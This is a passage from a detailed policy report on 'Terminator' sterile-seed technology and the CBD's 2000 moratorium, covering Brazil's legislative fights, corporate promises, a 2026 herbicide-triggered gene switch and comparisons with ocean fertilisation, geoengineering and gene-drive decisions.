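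Sciarra's 2007 bill would have allowed sterile seed in "bioreactor plants", crops engineered to make drugs or industrial substances. Supporters of GURTs had used the same example in the treaty talks. A transcript from the Senado Federal shows that the agriculture committees of both houses held a joint hearing on the bill. The bill then made little progress until July 2013. By October it was before the lower house's constitution and justice committee, and opponents had launched a petition that eventually collected 71,217 signatures, according to ActionAid Brasil.

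The governing Workers' Party and its ally, the PMDB, obstructed the committee's vote on the bill. In January 2014, Branco (2014) still described the discussions as well advanced. A month later, ETC Group's *Suicide at the Carnaval?* (2014) warned that deputies might push the bill through during Carnival. They did not, and the bill never became law.

Alceu Moreira, a PMDB deputy, introduced the third bill on 14 April 2015. It kept the exception for bioreactor plants and added one for plants that growers multiply from cuttings or tubers instead of seed, such as sugar cane and eucalyptus. Farmers could still replant these crops if the seed were sterile, so the main objection to sterile seed largely does not apply, while the argument for containing modified genes remains.

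The third bill looked likely to pass. President Dilma Rousseff was politically weak and needed conservative votes, Kátia Abreu had become agriculture minister, and Irajá Abreu chaired the lower house's agriculture committee. Gerson Teixeira, a specialist in agricultural development who opposed the bill, told IHU that he saw little chance of stopping it.

ETC Group argued in *Brazil Aims to Torpedo International Moratorium on Terminator Seeds* (2015) that the bill would violate the moratorium. That overstates the case, because a country that relaxes a criminal law departs from paragraph 23 only if it then approves a product without the evidence the paragraph asks for. But ETC Group was right that the stakes were high, since Brazil is one of the world's largest markets for modified seed and no other country had a ban as strict.

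Teixeira's pessimism turned out to be wrong. In August 2019, *Resumo Executivo* (2019), from the congressional farm caucus (FPA), which supported the bill, listed it as still waiting for the lower house to create a special committee. The government's legislative record, Presidência da República's *Lei nº 11.105 de 24 de março de 2005* (2005), listed no repeal as of 28 November 2025. The one amendment it listed, from 2007, changed the article on the expert commission but not the ban.

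### New owners for the patent and the promise

In August 2006, soon after the Curitiba meeting, Monsanto agreed to pay $1.5 billion for Delta and Pine Land, the company that had refused to promise anything. Monsanto completed the purchase in June 2007, after the US Justice Department made it sell a competing cotton-seed business.

The purchase gave Monsanto a share of the patent and seemed to close the largest gap in the companies' promises. But Monsanto had already narrowed its own promise to food crops, which left out cotton. Monsanto kept repeating this narrower promise, though it did not sell sterile cotton.

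The German company Bayer bought Monsanto in June 2018 for about $63 billion and dropped the Monsanto name. A buyer takes on a company's debts and contracts, but Shapiro's 1999 letter was neither, and it has no clause about later owners. The promise carried over to Bayer mainly as something critics could quote. It is unclear whether Bayer considers itself bound, and there has been no product to test this.

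By then the original patent had expired. Its term ended in March 2015, seventeen years after the grant, and the European version expired later that year. Anyone may now use the 1998 design for free. The patent was one of more than 50 GURT patents worldwide, so a company that wanted a newer design might still need a licence.

### Sterility as a way to contain genes

Research on engineered sterility continued, mostly as a way to stop modified genes from spreading. The European Union funded a project called Transcontainer, which was led by scientists at Wageningen in the Netherlands and ran for about three years from 2006. Its researchers tried putting the added gene in the chloroplasts, parts of the cell that most crops do not pass on through pollen. They also tried to keep plants from flowering and to make plants whose fertility a grower could switch off and later restore.

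ETC Group called the seed from such reversible systems "zombie" seed. The name was exaggerated, but the objection was fair, because a farmer who must buy a treatment before saved seed will sprout depends on the supplier almost as much as one whose saved seed is sterile. About four years after Curitiba, La Via Campesina, the small farmers' movement, warned that policymakers and industry were again considering GURTs.

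Stockdale and Millwood's *Transgene Bioconfinement* (2023) is the best later survey of this research, and it also describes how the original Terminator system performed. Researchers tested an early version in tobacco, using two parent lines. The recombinase cut out the blocking sequence as planned, but the seeds were not sterile, probably because the cotton promoter worked poorly in tobacco and the plants made too little of the lethal protein. The developers moved on to the simpler one-parent design, for which Stockdale and Millwood found no data on sterility. Either Delta and Pine Land had results that it never published, or its system never produced the sterile seed that governments and campaigners argued about for eight years.

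Other methods of containment worked better, though unevenly:

- In pine, 97 percent of the lines that researchers modified to make no pollen did so, and nine of those lines stayed free of pollen through two years outdoors. The same approach in poplar stunted 17 of 18 lines.
- In one tobacco experiment, a recombinase removed an inserted gene from the offspring with an efficiency that ranged from 3.8 to 81.5 percent, depending on the line.
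- A different recombinase system removed the inserted genes from all the pollen and seed of several tobacco lines.

The last of these would leave a farmer with living seed that had lost the trait he paid for. Its developers wanted to keep genes from spreading, but a company could use it to protect sales, with much the same effect as a T-GURT.

Stockdale and Millwood found no containment system in common commercial use after nearly thirty years of modified crops. They still thought the Terminator design could help in crops such as switchgrass, hemp and poplar when growers propagate them without seed. Moreira's bill would have exempted the same kind of plant.

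### A weedkiller in place of the antibiotic

The 1998 design used tetracycline as its trigger, a poor choice for farming because light breaks tetracycline down, its use on crops could breed resistant bacteria, and it is not approved as a gene switch for field crops. In June 2026, scientists at the seed company Corteva and two American research institutions published a replacement. They altered the bacterial repressor that normally responds to tetracycline so that it responds to sulfonylureas, a family of common weedkillers (McBride, Kakani and colleagues, 2026, *Design and evolution of the tetracycline repressor into sulfonylurea herbicide-responsive gene switches*).

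The researchers first examined the part of the repressor protein that binds tetracycline and chose 17 positions to change. They used a computer model to predict which changes there might make the protein bind a herbicide instead. They then made a very large collection of variants in bacteria and screened about 20,000 of them. Only 40 responded noticeably to the herbicide and still kept the gene off without it. Five more rounds of redesign and selection made the repressor several thousand times more sensitive. In plants, it keeps a chosen gene off until the herbicide makes it release the DNA. The plants also need a resistance gene to protect them from the herbicide.

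In most tests the switch controlled a gene for a red fluorescent protein, which let the team see where the switch had worked. In rice it controlled two genes that make leaf tissue grow into new plants.

| Plant | Treatment | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco | Spraying or watering at the registered dose | Strong activation in whole plants |
| Soybean | Herbicide in the soil | Strong activation in the leaves |
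| Maize | Herbicide on pieces of leaf | Strong activation |
| Maize | Spraying or soaking the soil of greenhouse plants | No activation |
| Rice | Herbicide on leaf tissue in culture | Tissue grew into healthy, fertile plants |
| Thale cress | Spraying at a quarter of the usual dose | Activation by three related herbicides, but not by the one that works best in tobacco |

The approach probably failed in maize because maize breaks the herbicide down quickly. McBride and colleagues expect each crop to need its own combination of repressor and chemical.

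In tobacco, they next put the repressor under its own control, which made the switch far more sensitive but let a faint signal through in untreated plants. Then they added a short piece of RNA that destroys the repressor's genetic message once the herbicide activates the switch. One treatment of young plants now kept the gene on for the rest of their lives in every tissue examined, including the seeds.

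McBride and colleagues also put an insect toxin under the control of the switch. Caterpillars ate all the untreated pieces of tobacco leaf and left the treated ones intact. This is a small-scale T-GURT, since the valuable trait works only after somebody applies a chemical. They suggest that the switch could produce "single-season traits" and present this as a safety benefit because the traits would not persist in the environment.

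How much farmers would be restricted depends on who sells the chemical that turns on the trait. If it is an ordinary weedkiller available from several suppliers, farmers can turn the trait on again the next year without asking the seed company. A company that wanted control would need a trigger that only it could sell, and the same method of redesigning the repressor might provide one.

The work addresses two obstacles that sterile seed faced in the 1990s. A company would no longer need an antibiotic, and it would have less trouble getting the signal to the right cells, because the herbicide moves through the plant and the RNA spreads the effect further. But McBride and colleagues did not use the switch to control a lethal gene. A faint leak that is harmless with a fluorescent protein could kill seed that the company needs for multiplication.

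The switch's reliability is also unproven. The team compared plants with and without the added RNA, using twelve plants in each group. Even if the switch had worked in all twelve, the true failure rate could have been as high as 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence. Showing that it fails in fewer than 1 plant in 100 would take about 300 plants with no failures. A failure rate of only 5 percent would let a seed dealer recover a fertile version of the variety.

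The three sets of rules would treat this switch differently. If it controlled an insect toxin, paragraph 23 would advise governments to refuse a field trial until there were data to justify it, and India would probably refuse to register the variety, but Brazil's ban would not apply. If it controlled fertility, it would clearly meet Brazil's definition. None of these rules affects the 2026 experiments, which took place in laboratories and greenhouses.

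### The evidence that the halt held

The evidence is strongest for sales. Public databases of approved modified crops, such as ISAAA's, list no variety engineered to make its harvested seed sterile. (They do list "male sterility", mainly in oilseed rape and maize. Those plants make no pollen but can still set seed, and breeders use them to produce hybrids.) A company would also find it hard to keep such a product secret, since it would have to sell the seed to thousands of farmers, some of whom would try to replant what they harvested.

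The patent expired in 2015, and no other company has started selling sterile seed in the eleven years since. This adds a little evidence that something besides the patent had kept them from doing so.

Field trials are harder to rule out. Industry and campaigners already disagreed about whether there had been any in Britain in 1999. Trial records may not settle such disputes, because American applicants can keep a gene's identity confidential, and a register might list a T-GURT trial only as a trial of insect resistance. The treaty's member governments also have no duty to report GURT trials to each other, and some countries publish few trial records.

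Whether a trial counts as a breach can also depend on how it is classified. The pine trees without pollen grew outdoors for two years, and similar eucalyptus trees grew outdoors for four. Both were engineered to be sterile, but they had no chemical trigger and were not meant to stop anyone from replanting. Most people would not call them GURTs, although the Brazilian definition might include them.

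Published research provides an independent check: McBride and colleagues write that no existing chemical switch is suitable for use in crops in the field. An earlier type, which responds to certain insecticides, looked promising in the early 2000s but was never widely adopted, partly because the approved chemicals move poorly through plants. Corteva has a commercial interest in presenting its own switch as new, but its scientists would probably know if a competitor were selling a working system, and reviewers could easily have caught a false claim.

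This evidence makes it very likely that nobody has sold a V-GURT and fairly likely that nobody has field-tested one. It is much less informative about T-GURTs. A record of approvals also cannot show whether any company wanted to apply but decided against it.

### Where the decision stands in December 2026

The Convention on Biological Diversity's online decision tracker lists paragraph 23 as "active", meaning that the parties have not withdrawn or replaced it. This status does not imply that anyone has checked whether governments follow the paragraph.

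COP17, in Yerevan in October 2026, discussed synthetic biology more broadly, but nothing reported from the meeting suggests that the parties reopened paragraph 23.

In June 2026, the European Parliament passed a regulation that makes it easier to get approval for gene-edited plants. It creates two categories (Davies, 2026, *EU passes gene editing regulation*). The first, with the lightest rules, is for plants that differ from their parent by no more than 20 genetic modifications, and the second is for all other plants made with the new techniques. The regulation covers edits to a plant's own genes and the transfer of genes that breeders could have introduced by crossing. The 1998 design uses genes from soapwort, bacteria and a virus, and Corteva's switch uses an altered bacterial gene, so both would remain under the EU's older, stricter rules for genetically modified crops.

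## Other technologies brought before the same treaty, 2008–2026

Since the last fight over sterile seed, campaigners have asked the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD) to halt ocean fertilisation, climate geoengineering and gene drives. The treaty's rules were much the same each time, but the technologies and their supporters differed widely, so comparing the results gives some idea of how much a text like paragraph 23 can do by itself.

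### Ocean fertilisation, 2008

In roughly a third of the ocean, plankton have too little iron but plenty of other nutrients. If a ship spreads dissolved iron there, the plankton multiply and take in carbon dioxide. When they die and sink deep enough, the carbon stays out of the atmosphere for centuries, but when animals eat them near the surface, most of it soon returns. Scientists had run about a dozen experiments spreading iron this way since 1993, and by 2007 a few companies hoped to sell credits for the stored carbon. One was Planktos, an American firm run by Russ George. It announced that it would spread iron west of the Galápagos but ran out of money in early 2008, before doing so.

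Campaign groups, including ETC Group, asked for a moratorium on ocean fertilisation, and in Bonn in May 2008 the parties came close to adopting one. In Decision IX/16 they asked governments to ensure that no ocean fertilisation takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and a global, effective system to control it. This went further in one respect than the seed decision of 2000, which only advised governments to refuse permits, because it asked governments to prevent the activity itself, whether or not anyone applied for permission.

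The treaty's parties made an exception for small scientific studies of ocean fertilization in coastal waters, as long as nobody used them to sell carbon credits. This exception didn't suit the research, because coastal water usually has enough iron already and useful experiments need to be done far out to sea.

Two other treaties, the London Convention of 1972 and its 1996 Protocol, govern dumping at sea. In October 2008 their members agreed that ocean fertilisation fell within their rules and that they should allow it only for "legitimate scientific research". They set no limit on the size of the research or its distance from the shore. They added a framework for judging proposals in 2010. In 2013 the Protocol's members adopted an amendment that would make such rules binding, but it takes effect only once two-thirds of them accept it, and a decade later only a handful had.

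The first test of the Bonn decision came from the country that had hosted the meeting. In January 2009 a German research ship was on its way to the Southern Ocean, with Indian and German scientists aboard, to spread several tonnes of iron far from any coast. Germany's environment ministry objected that the experiment broke the new decision. The research ministry suspended it, commissioned scientific and legal reviews, and then let it go ahead. (Little carbon sank, largely because small crustaceans ate the bloom.)

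The second test went worse. In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation used a fishing boat to spread about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate in the Pacific, some 370 kilometres west of Haida Gwaii, an archipelago in British Columbia. Russ George was the chief scientist. The Haida village of Old Massett had put about C$2.5 million into the project, hoping to bring back its salmon and earn money from carbon credits. Canada belongs to both the CBD and the London Protocol, and its law requires a permit for dumping at sea, which the company did not have. Most people learned of the release that October, when the Guardian reported it. Federal officers searched the company's offices in 2013, but no prosecution seems to have followed.

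Old Massett needed only one boat for a few weeks, whereas a seed company needs thousands of customers, and the iron was in the water before anyone objected. The decision may still have had some effect afterwards, since the project does not seem to have sold any credits and nobody is known to have repeated it on that scale.

### Climate geoengineering, 2010

At their next conference, in Nagoya in October 2010, the parties took up geoengineering as a whole. ETC Group and its allies wanted a moratorium that included outdoor experiments. In decision X/33, the parties said that no climate-related geoengineering "that may affect biodiversity" should take place until it had an adequate scientific basis and its risks had been properly considered. But this was only guidance for governments to consider, so it was weaker than the wording on iron.

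The definition, in a footnote, covers any technology that deliberately reduces the sunlight reaching the Earth, or takes carbon out of the air, on a large enough scale that it may affect biodiversity. The parties excluded little besides the capture of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels before it reaches the atmosphere, so the definition, read literally, covers both a mirror in space and a very large tree plantation.

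They also exempted small scientific studies in a "controlled setting", if the researchers assess the possible effects beforehand. Some readers take a controlled setting to mean a laboratory, while others think it includes carefully managed outdoor trials. The dispute may not matter much, because a small trial arguably isn't geoengineering under the footnote. On that reading, the decision doesn't cover experiments, only large-scale use, which nobody has been ready to attempt.

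Several outdoor projects have since tested how much protection the text gives:

- In Britain, a project called SPICE planned to spray water from a balloon at a height of one kilometre, as practice for spraying particles much higher up. The researchers cancelled the trial in 2012, citing a dispute over a patent and the lack of rules for such work.
- In 2021 Harvard researchers wanted to test a balloon over northern Sweden. The first flight would have released nothing. The Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, objected, and the Swedish Space Corporation called off the flight. Harvard ended the project in 2024.
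- In Australia, researchers with government funding have sprayed seawater mist over the Great Barrier Reef since 2020, to see whether brighter clouds could shade the coral. They present it as local protection for a reef, not as an attempt to alter the climate.
- In 2022 the founder of an American start-up, Make Sunsets, launched balloons carrying a few grams of sulphur dioxide from Mexico, without asking the government. The company later sold "cooling credits".

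Mexico responded in January 2023 by announcing that it would prohibit such experiments, citing the CBD's decision as a reason. On a strict reading, the decision didn't cover a few grams of gas, but it still helped Mexican officials present a national ban as something the world's governments had already agreed on. Make Sunsets moved its launches to the United States, which is not a party to the CBD.

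In May 2025 the British government's research agency ARIA announced about £57 million for work on cooling the climate, including some small outdoor trials. So two parties to the treaty, Britain and Australia, have funded outdoor work since 2010. Neither has withdrawn from the decision or, by its own account, broken it. The trials that organisers called off had faced patent problems or local opposition, and the treaty text seems to have been at most a supporting argument for cancelling them.

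### Gene drives, 2016–2018

An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to about half of its offspring. An engineered gene drive raises that share to nearly all, so a modification can spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Researchers hope to use drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and against rats and mice that eat seabirds' eggs on islands.

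A gene drive is close to the opposite of sterile seed, because it is meant to persist and spread, and could do so across a border. Fear of that spread is reasonable, though campaigners were mostly wrong to fear the same of Terminator.

More than 160 campaign groups called for a moratorium on gene drives at the conference in Cancún in December 2016. The parties did not agree to one, but they noted that their earlier advice to take a precautionary approach to synthetic biology could also apply to some organisms with gene drives.

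The campaigners tried again in Sharm el-Sheikh in November 2018. Some of the firmest resistance now came from African governments, many of which had opposed Terminator. Malaria kills hundreds of thousands of people a year, most of them African children, and Target Malaria, a research group with Gates Foundation funding, was working in several African countries. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Biología sintética* (2018), a draft from the last days of the talks, begins by recognising that synthetic biology is developing rapidly and has potential benefits. Under the seed decision, by contrast, anyone seeking approval for sale has to show a benefit first.

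In decision 14/19 the parties called on governments to consider releasing gene-drive organisms, even for experiments, only when:

1. somebody has carried out a scientifically sound risk assessment, case by case;
2. measures are in place to avoid or reduce harm, as appropriate; and
3. where appropriate, the government has "sought or obtained" the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities who might be affected.

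Governments had kept the phrase "case by case" out of the text on sterile seed in Curitiba, but it was now part of the first condition for gene drives, which are harder to recall. The third condition had no counterpart in the seed text, but the word "or" weakens it badly, because a government that asks a village for consent and is refused has still sought it. CBD Alliance's *Target 17* (2022), a position paper from a network of campaign groups, interprets the decision as also requiring consent at the global level before anyone uses gene drives. The parties did not write that requirement into these conditions, though a technology that can cross borders might call for it.

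Both sides claimed the result as a victory, as they had with paragraph 23. Campaigners said that the UN had acted to slow gene drives, while supporters of the research pointed out that the parties had refused a moratorium.

There is no known release of an engineered gene drive into the wild. Target Malaria released modified mosquitoes in Burkina Faso in 2019, but they were sterile males without a drive, a first step meant to build experience. In August 2025 Burkina Faso's military government ordered the group to stop all its work there. It is hard to credit the treaty text for the lack of a release, since the drive mosquitoes were not ready.

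Insects engineered for sterility have been a practical success. Companies have released them in very large numbers in Brazil and the United States to suppress wild populations. Unlike sterile seeds, sterile mosquitoes don't stop farmers from saving stock for the next year. Engineered sterility itself has therefore not been taboo, even in Brazil, where putting it into a seed can be punished with prison.

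### The IUCN vote of 2025

The demand for a moratorium returned in October 2025 at the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), best known for its Red List of threatened species. The IUCN's members include governments, public agencies, conservation groups and indigenous peoples' organisations. It is not a treaty body, and its resolutions are not decisions of the CBD. They record members' views and may influence governments, but they create no obligations.

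At IUCN's congress in Abu Dhabi, members voted on a moratorium on genetically engineering wild species, which would have covered gene drives. The motion reportedly failed by one vote. Members did adopt a policy on synthetic biology in conservation that favours judging each use on its merits.

IUCN counts the votes of governments and those of its other members separately, and a motion needs a majority in both groups. One vote in one group can therefore defeat a motion that most members support. However, a near miss at IUCN is weak evidence about the chances of a moratorium in the CBD, where campaigners would need consensus. Even a clear win in Abu Dhabi would have left them far from that.

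### Why the treaty's decisions on biotechnology have become weaker

In 2000 the parties advised governments to refuse a technology until evidence justified it, but in 2018 they told governments how to allow one. Tsioumani and Rabitz (2025), in *The De-Legalization of Novel Biotechnology Governance under the Convention on Biological Diversity*, argue that this change is part of a general weakening of the CBD's rules on biotechnology since about 2010. They use a measure from political science that rates international rules by how far they bind states, how precisely they are worded, and whether any third party has authority to interpret and apply them. They test the claim on the conferences of 2022 and 2024.

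Their first evidence concerns genetic data. Companies that once needed a sample of a plant or microbe can now often work from its genetic sequence in a database, which lets them avoid laws requiring them to share profits with the country of origin. The parties agreed to examine the problem in 2016, when a campaigner quoted in GMWatch's *Four steps forward, one leap back on global governance of synthetic biology* called for "an equally fast decision" because the technology was moving fast. They agreed to set up a global fund in 2022 and settled how it would work in 2024. Governments are only invited to encourage companies to pay into it, and both the rates and the list of industries are "indicative". In 2010, the parties had adopted a binding protocol on the related question of physical samples.

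The second concerns risk assessment under the Cartagena Protocol. Its members considered writing guidance on gene drives and on modified fish. They dropped the fish and focused the gene drive guidance on mosquitoes, although researchers are also working on gene drives in rodents. The guidance is voluntary, and in 2024 the members "welcomed" it without adopting it. They chose not to amend the protocol's mandatory criteria for assessing risk.

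Synthetic biology is the third technology, and the most informative about whether a treaty can keep up with a fast-moving field. The term covers almost any modern way of redesigning living things, and scientists have no agreed definition of it. The parties first took it up in 2012. In 2018 they agreed on the need to regularly scan for new developments and assess them, and in 2022 they set up a process to do it. The expert group picked out five subjects for closer study, including gene drives, vaccines that spread by themselves through wild animals, and the combination of synthetic biology with artificial intelligence. In 2024 the parties "noted" the group's work but mentioned none of the five subjects. Third World Network reports that the group had recommended detailed assessments, and that delegates dropped the recommendation after strong opposition. The parties instead ordered a plan for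 training and technology transfer.

Tsioumani and Rabitz's claim that the conference "gutted" the scanning process is a little too strong. The same decision set up a new expert group, which met in Montreal in May 2026. Its task included identifying possible negative effects as well as benefits, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Ad Hoc Technical Expert Group on Synthetic Biology* (2026). But the parties gave up a standing commitment to look into particular dangers that experts had already named.

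Tsioumani and Rabitz's explanation is mainly about who profits. In the 1990s most developing countries had little or no biotechnology industry, and they expected a few large exporters to get the gains while they themselves bore the risks. The European Union wanted strict international rules that matched its own, partly because its companies were behind those of the United States and Canada. Since then China, India and Brazil have become major producers. Brazil now appears to want the CBD to pull back from regulating biotechnology, a judgement the researchers base partly on their own observation of the talks. The African Union has become interested in gene editing for farming, and the EU has been loosening its rules for some gene-edited crops. Environmental groups have largely moved on to climate change, and only a few still press the CBD for precaution.

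This account is persuasive about the coalitions but less so about the law, at least on sterile seed. Tsioumani and Rabitz cite the seed decision as an example of the CBD's earlier, robust responses, yet it does poorly on all three parts of their own measure. It looks strong beside the 2018 text because it makes refusal the default. They also consider whether today's soft decisions are steps towards harder ones, as voluntary guidelines were before the protocol of 2010. They think the evidence points the other way, but two conferences are not many to judge by. At their next meeting, in Ecuador in 2028, the parties are due to start reviewing whether the fund works.

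Their account implies that the parties probably could not agree on anything like paragraph 23 today. Brazil, which helped save the paragraph in 2006, might well object. But the consensus rule that now obstructs new restrictions also protects paragraph 23, because removing it would also require consensus.

### Synthetic biology at COP17

The July–August 2026 SBSTTA meeting gives some support to the idea of a retreat. Its draft decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), opens with the plan for training and technology transfer. Delegates could not agree whether the parties should "adopt" the plan or "take note of" it, or whether to call it voluntary. They also left wording on precaution and on scanning for new developments in brackets. Third World Network reports that delegates ran short of time and left the main disagreements to COP17.

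The parties reached a decision on synthetic biology in Yerevan that October. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists it with other scientific topics, among nearly 50 decisions, but does not describe its contents, so it is unclear how the parties settled the wording on precaution. A new moratorium would have departed sharply from the draft, and the secretariat announced none.

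### The cases compared

In the table, "approval" means permission that a sponsor had to get from a government before using the technology. The table omits the IUCN vote because it was not a decision under the treaty.

| Case and main text | How broad the class is | Sponsors with strong motives | Approval needed before use | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sterile seed (2000) | Fairly narrow: gene switches that restrict reuse | Yes at first: a seed company and the US agriculture department | Yes, wherever modified crops need a permit | No sales, and probably no field trials of V-GURTs |
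| Ocean fertilisation (2008) | Narrow | A few small firms and one village | Yes in Canada, but a boat could sail without it | An approved experiment in 2009 and an unapproved release in 2012; no industry |
| Climate geoengineering (2010) | Very broad | Researchers and some start-ups, with no large buyer | Often none for small releases | Small outdoor tests, some of them cancelled; no large-scale use |
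| Gene drives (2018) | Narrow | Yes: groups fighting malaria, with charitable money | Yes, under biosafety laws | No known release; research continues |
| Synthetic biology (2012–2026) | Broadest, with no agreed definition | Yes: many industries and governments | Depends on the product and the country | No halt; some products on sale |

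## Why the halt on sterile seeds lasted

The treaty's decision on sterile seed has held better than its decision on ocean fertilisation, even though the ocean decision is more demanding of governments, so wording alone can't explain why nobody has sold the seed. Seven other explanations are possible, and most of them can be true together. But they lead to different predictions about where companies would have kept trying, who would have resisted them, and what would have happened when a promise weakened or a patent ran out.

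### Other ways to make farmers buy again

Companies may have given up little by forgoing sterile seeds, because hybrids, patents and contracts already protected their sales. If so, they would have lost interest in the technology first where those protections worked, and kept pursuing it where they didn't.

American courts gave seed companies most of what they needed. In J.E.M. v. Pioneer (2001), the Supreme Court confirmed that companies could patent seed and said that patent holders could stop farmers from replanting their harvest. Bowman v. Monsanto (2013) closed a remaining loophole. Vernon Bowman, an Indiana farmer, bought Monsanto's herbicide-tolerant soybeans for his main crop each year, under a licence to plant them for one season. For a riskier late crop, he bought cheap beans from a grain elevator, which buys local harvests to sell as food and feed. Most of his neighbours grew Monsanto's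 soybeans, so many of the cheap beans carried the tolerance gene. He planted them, killed the plants without the gene by spraying herbicide, and saved seed from the rest. He harvested eight late crops this way.

When Monsanto sued, Bowman relied on patent exhaustion, the rule that a patent holder loses control over a particular article after an authorised sale. The court ruled unanimously against him. Buying a patented bean gives the right to eat it, resell it or feed it to animals, but not to plant it, because planting makes new copies of the invention. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the patent would protect the invention for only one sale. Bowman had to pay $84,456. The court limited its ruling to his situation and did not decide whether the same rule would apply if a product copied itself outside its owner's control.

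The case shows that the legal substitute worked but was laborious. Monsanto had to find out what one farmer was doing and pursue him through three courts. If his neighbours had been growing sterile varieties, the beans from the elevator would not have sprouted. The ruling also came fourteen years after Monsanto's promise, so it can help explain only the later years of the halt.

American cotton growers needed even less persuading to buy new seed. Most farmers in Delta and Pine Land's main home market already did so every season, according to the company's annual report for 2006. Farmers who save cottonseed need a processor to strip off its fuzz before modern machines can plant it. The company was also breeding hybrid cotton for China and India, and its Indian subsidiary had begun selling small quantities of modified hybrids. Good hybrids would have weakened the case for sterile seed in both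 countries, where farmers might otherwise have replanted saved seed.

The economic studies, however, suggest that companies did have a use for sterile seeds. Srinivasan and Thirtle (2000), in *Understanding the emergence of terminator technologies*, treat sterility as a response to inadequate existing protection. *Potential economic impacts of terminator technologies* (2003) estimates that sterility would more than triple the share of an invention's value that its owner can capture, and that private research spending might double or triple as a result. For example, a company that now keeps 20 cents of each dollar of value its seed creates would keep more than 60. Nobody had a working product to check these forecasts against.

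Both views can be right about different farmers. Shi (2006), in *Intellectual Property Rights, Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs), and Strategic Behavior*, works out when sterility is profitable. When farmers already buy seed every year, the company gains only if it saves more on policing its patents than it spends on adding the sterility system. The gain could easily be zero in Mississippi, but it would be much larger in a country where farmers replant and nobody enforces patents, the kind of country where Delta and Pine Land hoped to sell. Even there, a company had other options. ICAC suggested that a government could pay a one-time fee for a gene and give the seed away, or collect a fee when farmers brought their cotton in for processing. Either plan needed a competent seed system, which many of these countries lacked.

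### A seed that did not reliably work

Progress on sterile seeds was slow everywhere, including in countries with no moratorium, as one would expect if the technology was the obstacle. In November 2000 Delta and Pine Land told investors that sterile seed was several years from sale, and six years later it gave the same estimate.

EcoNexus' *V-GURTs (Terminator)* (2005), written by an opponent of the technology, found no complete, working plant described in the scientific literature. It also points out that if each of four components works 95 percent of the time, all four work together only about 81 percent of the time. For the whole system to work 99 percent of the time, each component would need to work about 99.75 percent of the time. The calculation assumes that the components fail independently, and some failures would hurt the company instead of letting farmers grow saved seed. For example,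 a plant that shut down its repressor gene would make sterile seed too early, while the company was still multiplying its stock.

Melvin Oliver, the inventor, gave a more positive account. *Terminator Genes*, a magazine article by Wright and Clark from about 2003, reports that he got the system to work in tobacco in 2000 and said it had blocked germination in 100 percent of the seed. Stockdale and Millwood found no published sterility data for the redesigned system, so the result is hard to assess. If Oliver had tested 60 seeds, for example, and none had sprouted, the true failure rate could still have been about 5 percent. After the tobacco work, Delta and Pine Land took over the research and found cotton difficult, partly because the company wanted a trigger other than tetracycline.

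The halt itself may have caused the delay, since a company that expects governments to refuse its product has little reason to spend money perfecting it. But paragraph 23 did not clearly discourage related work, such as trees engineered to make no pollen, and none of that work has come into common use for containing modified genes either, so the difficulty extended well beyond sterile seed. Breeders do use engineered male sterility to produce hybrids, which suggests that companies can make plants reliably sterile when doing so is profitable. Male sterility is easier to engineer, though, because it doesn't require a switch that lets one generation of seed grow and kills the next.

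The critics wanted more laboratory work. One witness told a Canadian parliamentary committee that farmers need reliable seed, which GURTs could not yet offer, but that greenhouse data would be welcome (openparliament.ca). Those data did not arrive, and the Federation of German Scientists' *GURTs* (2006) reported that no peer-reviewed work since 2000 would justify changing the treaty's advice on field trials.

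### A few firms with reputations to protect

According to Shi, Syngenta, Monsanto, Aventis and DuPont had virtually the whole world market in genetically modified crops by 2000, so campaigners had only a few large targets. If concern for their reputations kept companies from selling sterile seed, we would expect the best-known companies to have given in, less exposed ones to have held out, and companies to have weakened their promises as public attention faded.

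That is roughly what happened. Novartis, which soon became part of Syngenta, joined Monsanto and AstraZeneca in February 2000, when it announced a long-standing policy against using GURTs to stop seed from germinating. Delta and Pine Land refused to promise anything, and Monsanto later narrowed its own promise to food crops. (Monsanto did add something. In a later statement, which the Genetic Literacy Project's *What’s the controversy over ‘terminator’ seeds?* quotes, the company said it had no research that would violate the narrower commitment. Its 1999 letter had promised nothing about research.)

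Shi found that the same companies kept filing and receiving GURT patents after their announcements, and that Syngenta probably owned more than half of all those granted. The only withdrawal Shi found was by BASF, which had taken over ExSeed. It dropped one application in Europe but maintained it in several other countries. This suggests that the companies thought the technology might be worth something. It does not show that they planned to break their word, because a patent costs little to keep and can be useful against rivals. Shi also identifies a T-GURT that Zeneca field-tested in Berkshire in 1999 and 2000, a potato with an alcohol-sensitive switch that controlled sprouting.

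Delta and Pine Land is hard to explain this way, because it had little public reputation to lose and still never sold any sterile seed. Its vice-president, Harry Collins, told Wright and Clark, "We never stopped," and in July 2001, a year after the Nairobi decision, the company took exclusive rights to market the technology.

Monsanto may have had some influence over Delta and Pine Land even before the merger. All but seven of the forty-odd cotton varieties that Delta and Pine Land sold in 2006 contained Monsanto's genes. Sterility is worth most in seed that carries a valuable trait, so Delta and Pine Land might have needed either Monsanto's cooperation or another company's genes. It was already buying licences from Syngenta and DuPont. There is no evidence that Monsanto used this leverage to stop sterile seed.

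Reputation also can't easily explain the years since 2015, when the original patent expired and any company, even an obscure one, could use the design. Shi's analysis suggests that none did because sterility gives a company a monopoly only if rivals can't copy the switch or the chemical that triggers it. The price of Monsanto's weedkiller Roundup fell from about $44 a gallon in 1997 to $28 in 2001, as its patent ran out and other producers entered the market. A sterile seed design that anyone can use is likewise worth less to each company that uses it.

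### The permit that already existed

Governments did not have to create a new agency to act on paragraph 23. Modified crops already needed approval in most places that grew them, so an official who wanted to follow the advice only had to withhold a permit. If this explains why the halt lasted, other halts should last only where companies need permits.

Delta and Pine Land could sell one type of herbicide-tolerant soybean without government approval because breeders had produced the trait without genetic engineering, but it had to wait for regulators to approve its genetically modified cotton. In Brazil, it began selling ordinary cotton seed in 2000, but the government did not approve Monsanto's insect-resistant cotton until March 2005. Ocean fertilisation contrasts even more sharply with modified seed, because a boat could sail without a permit.

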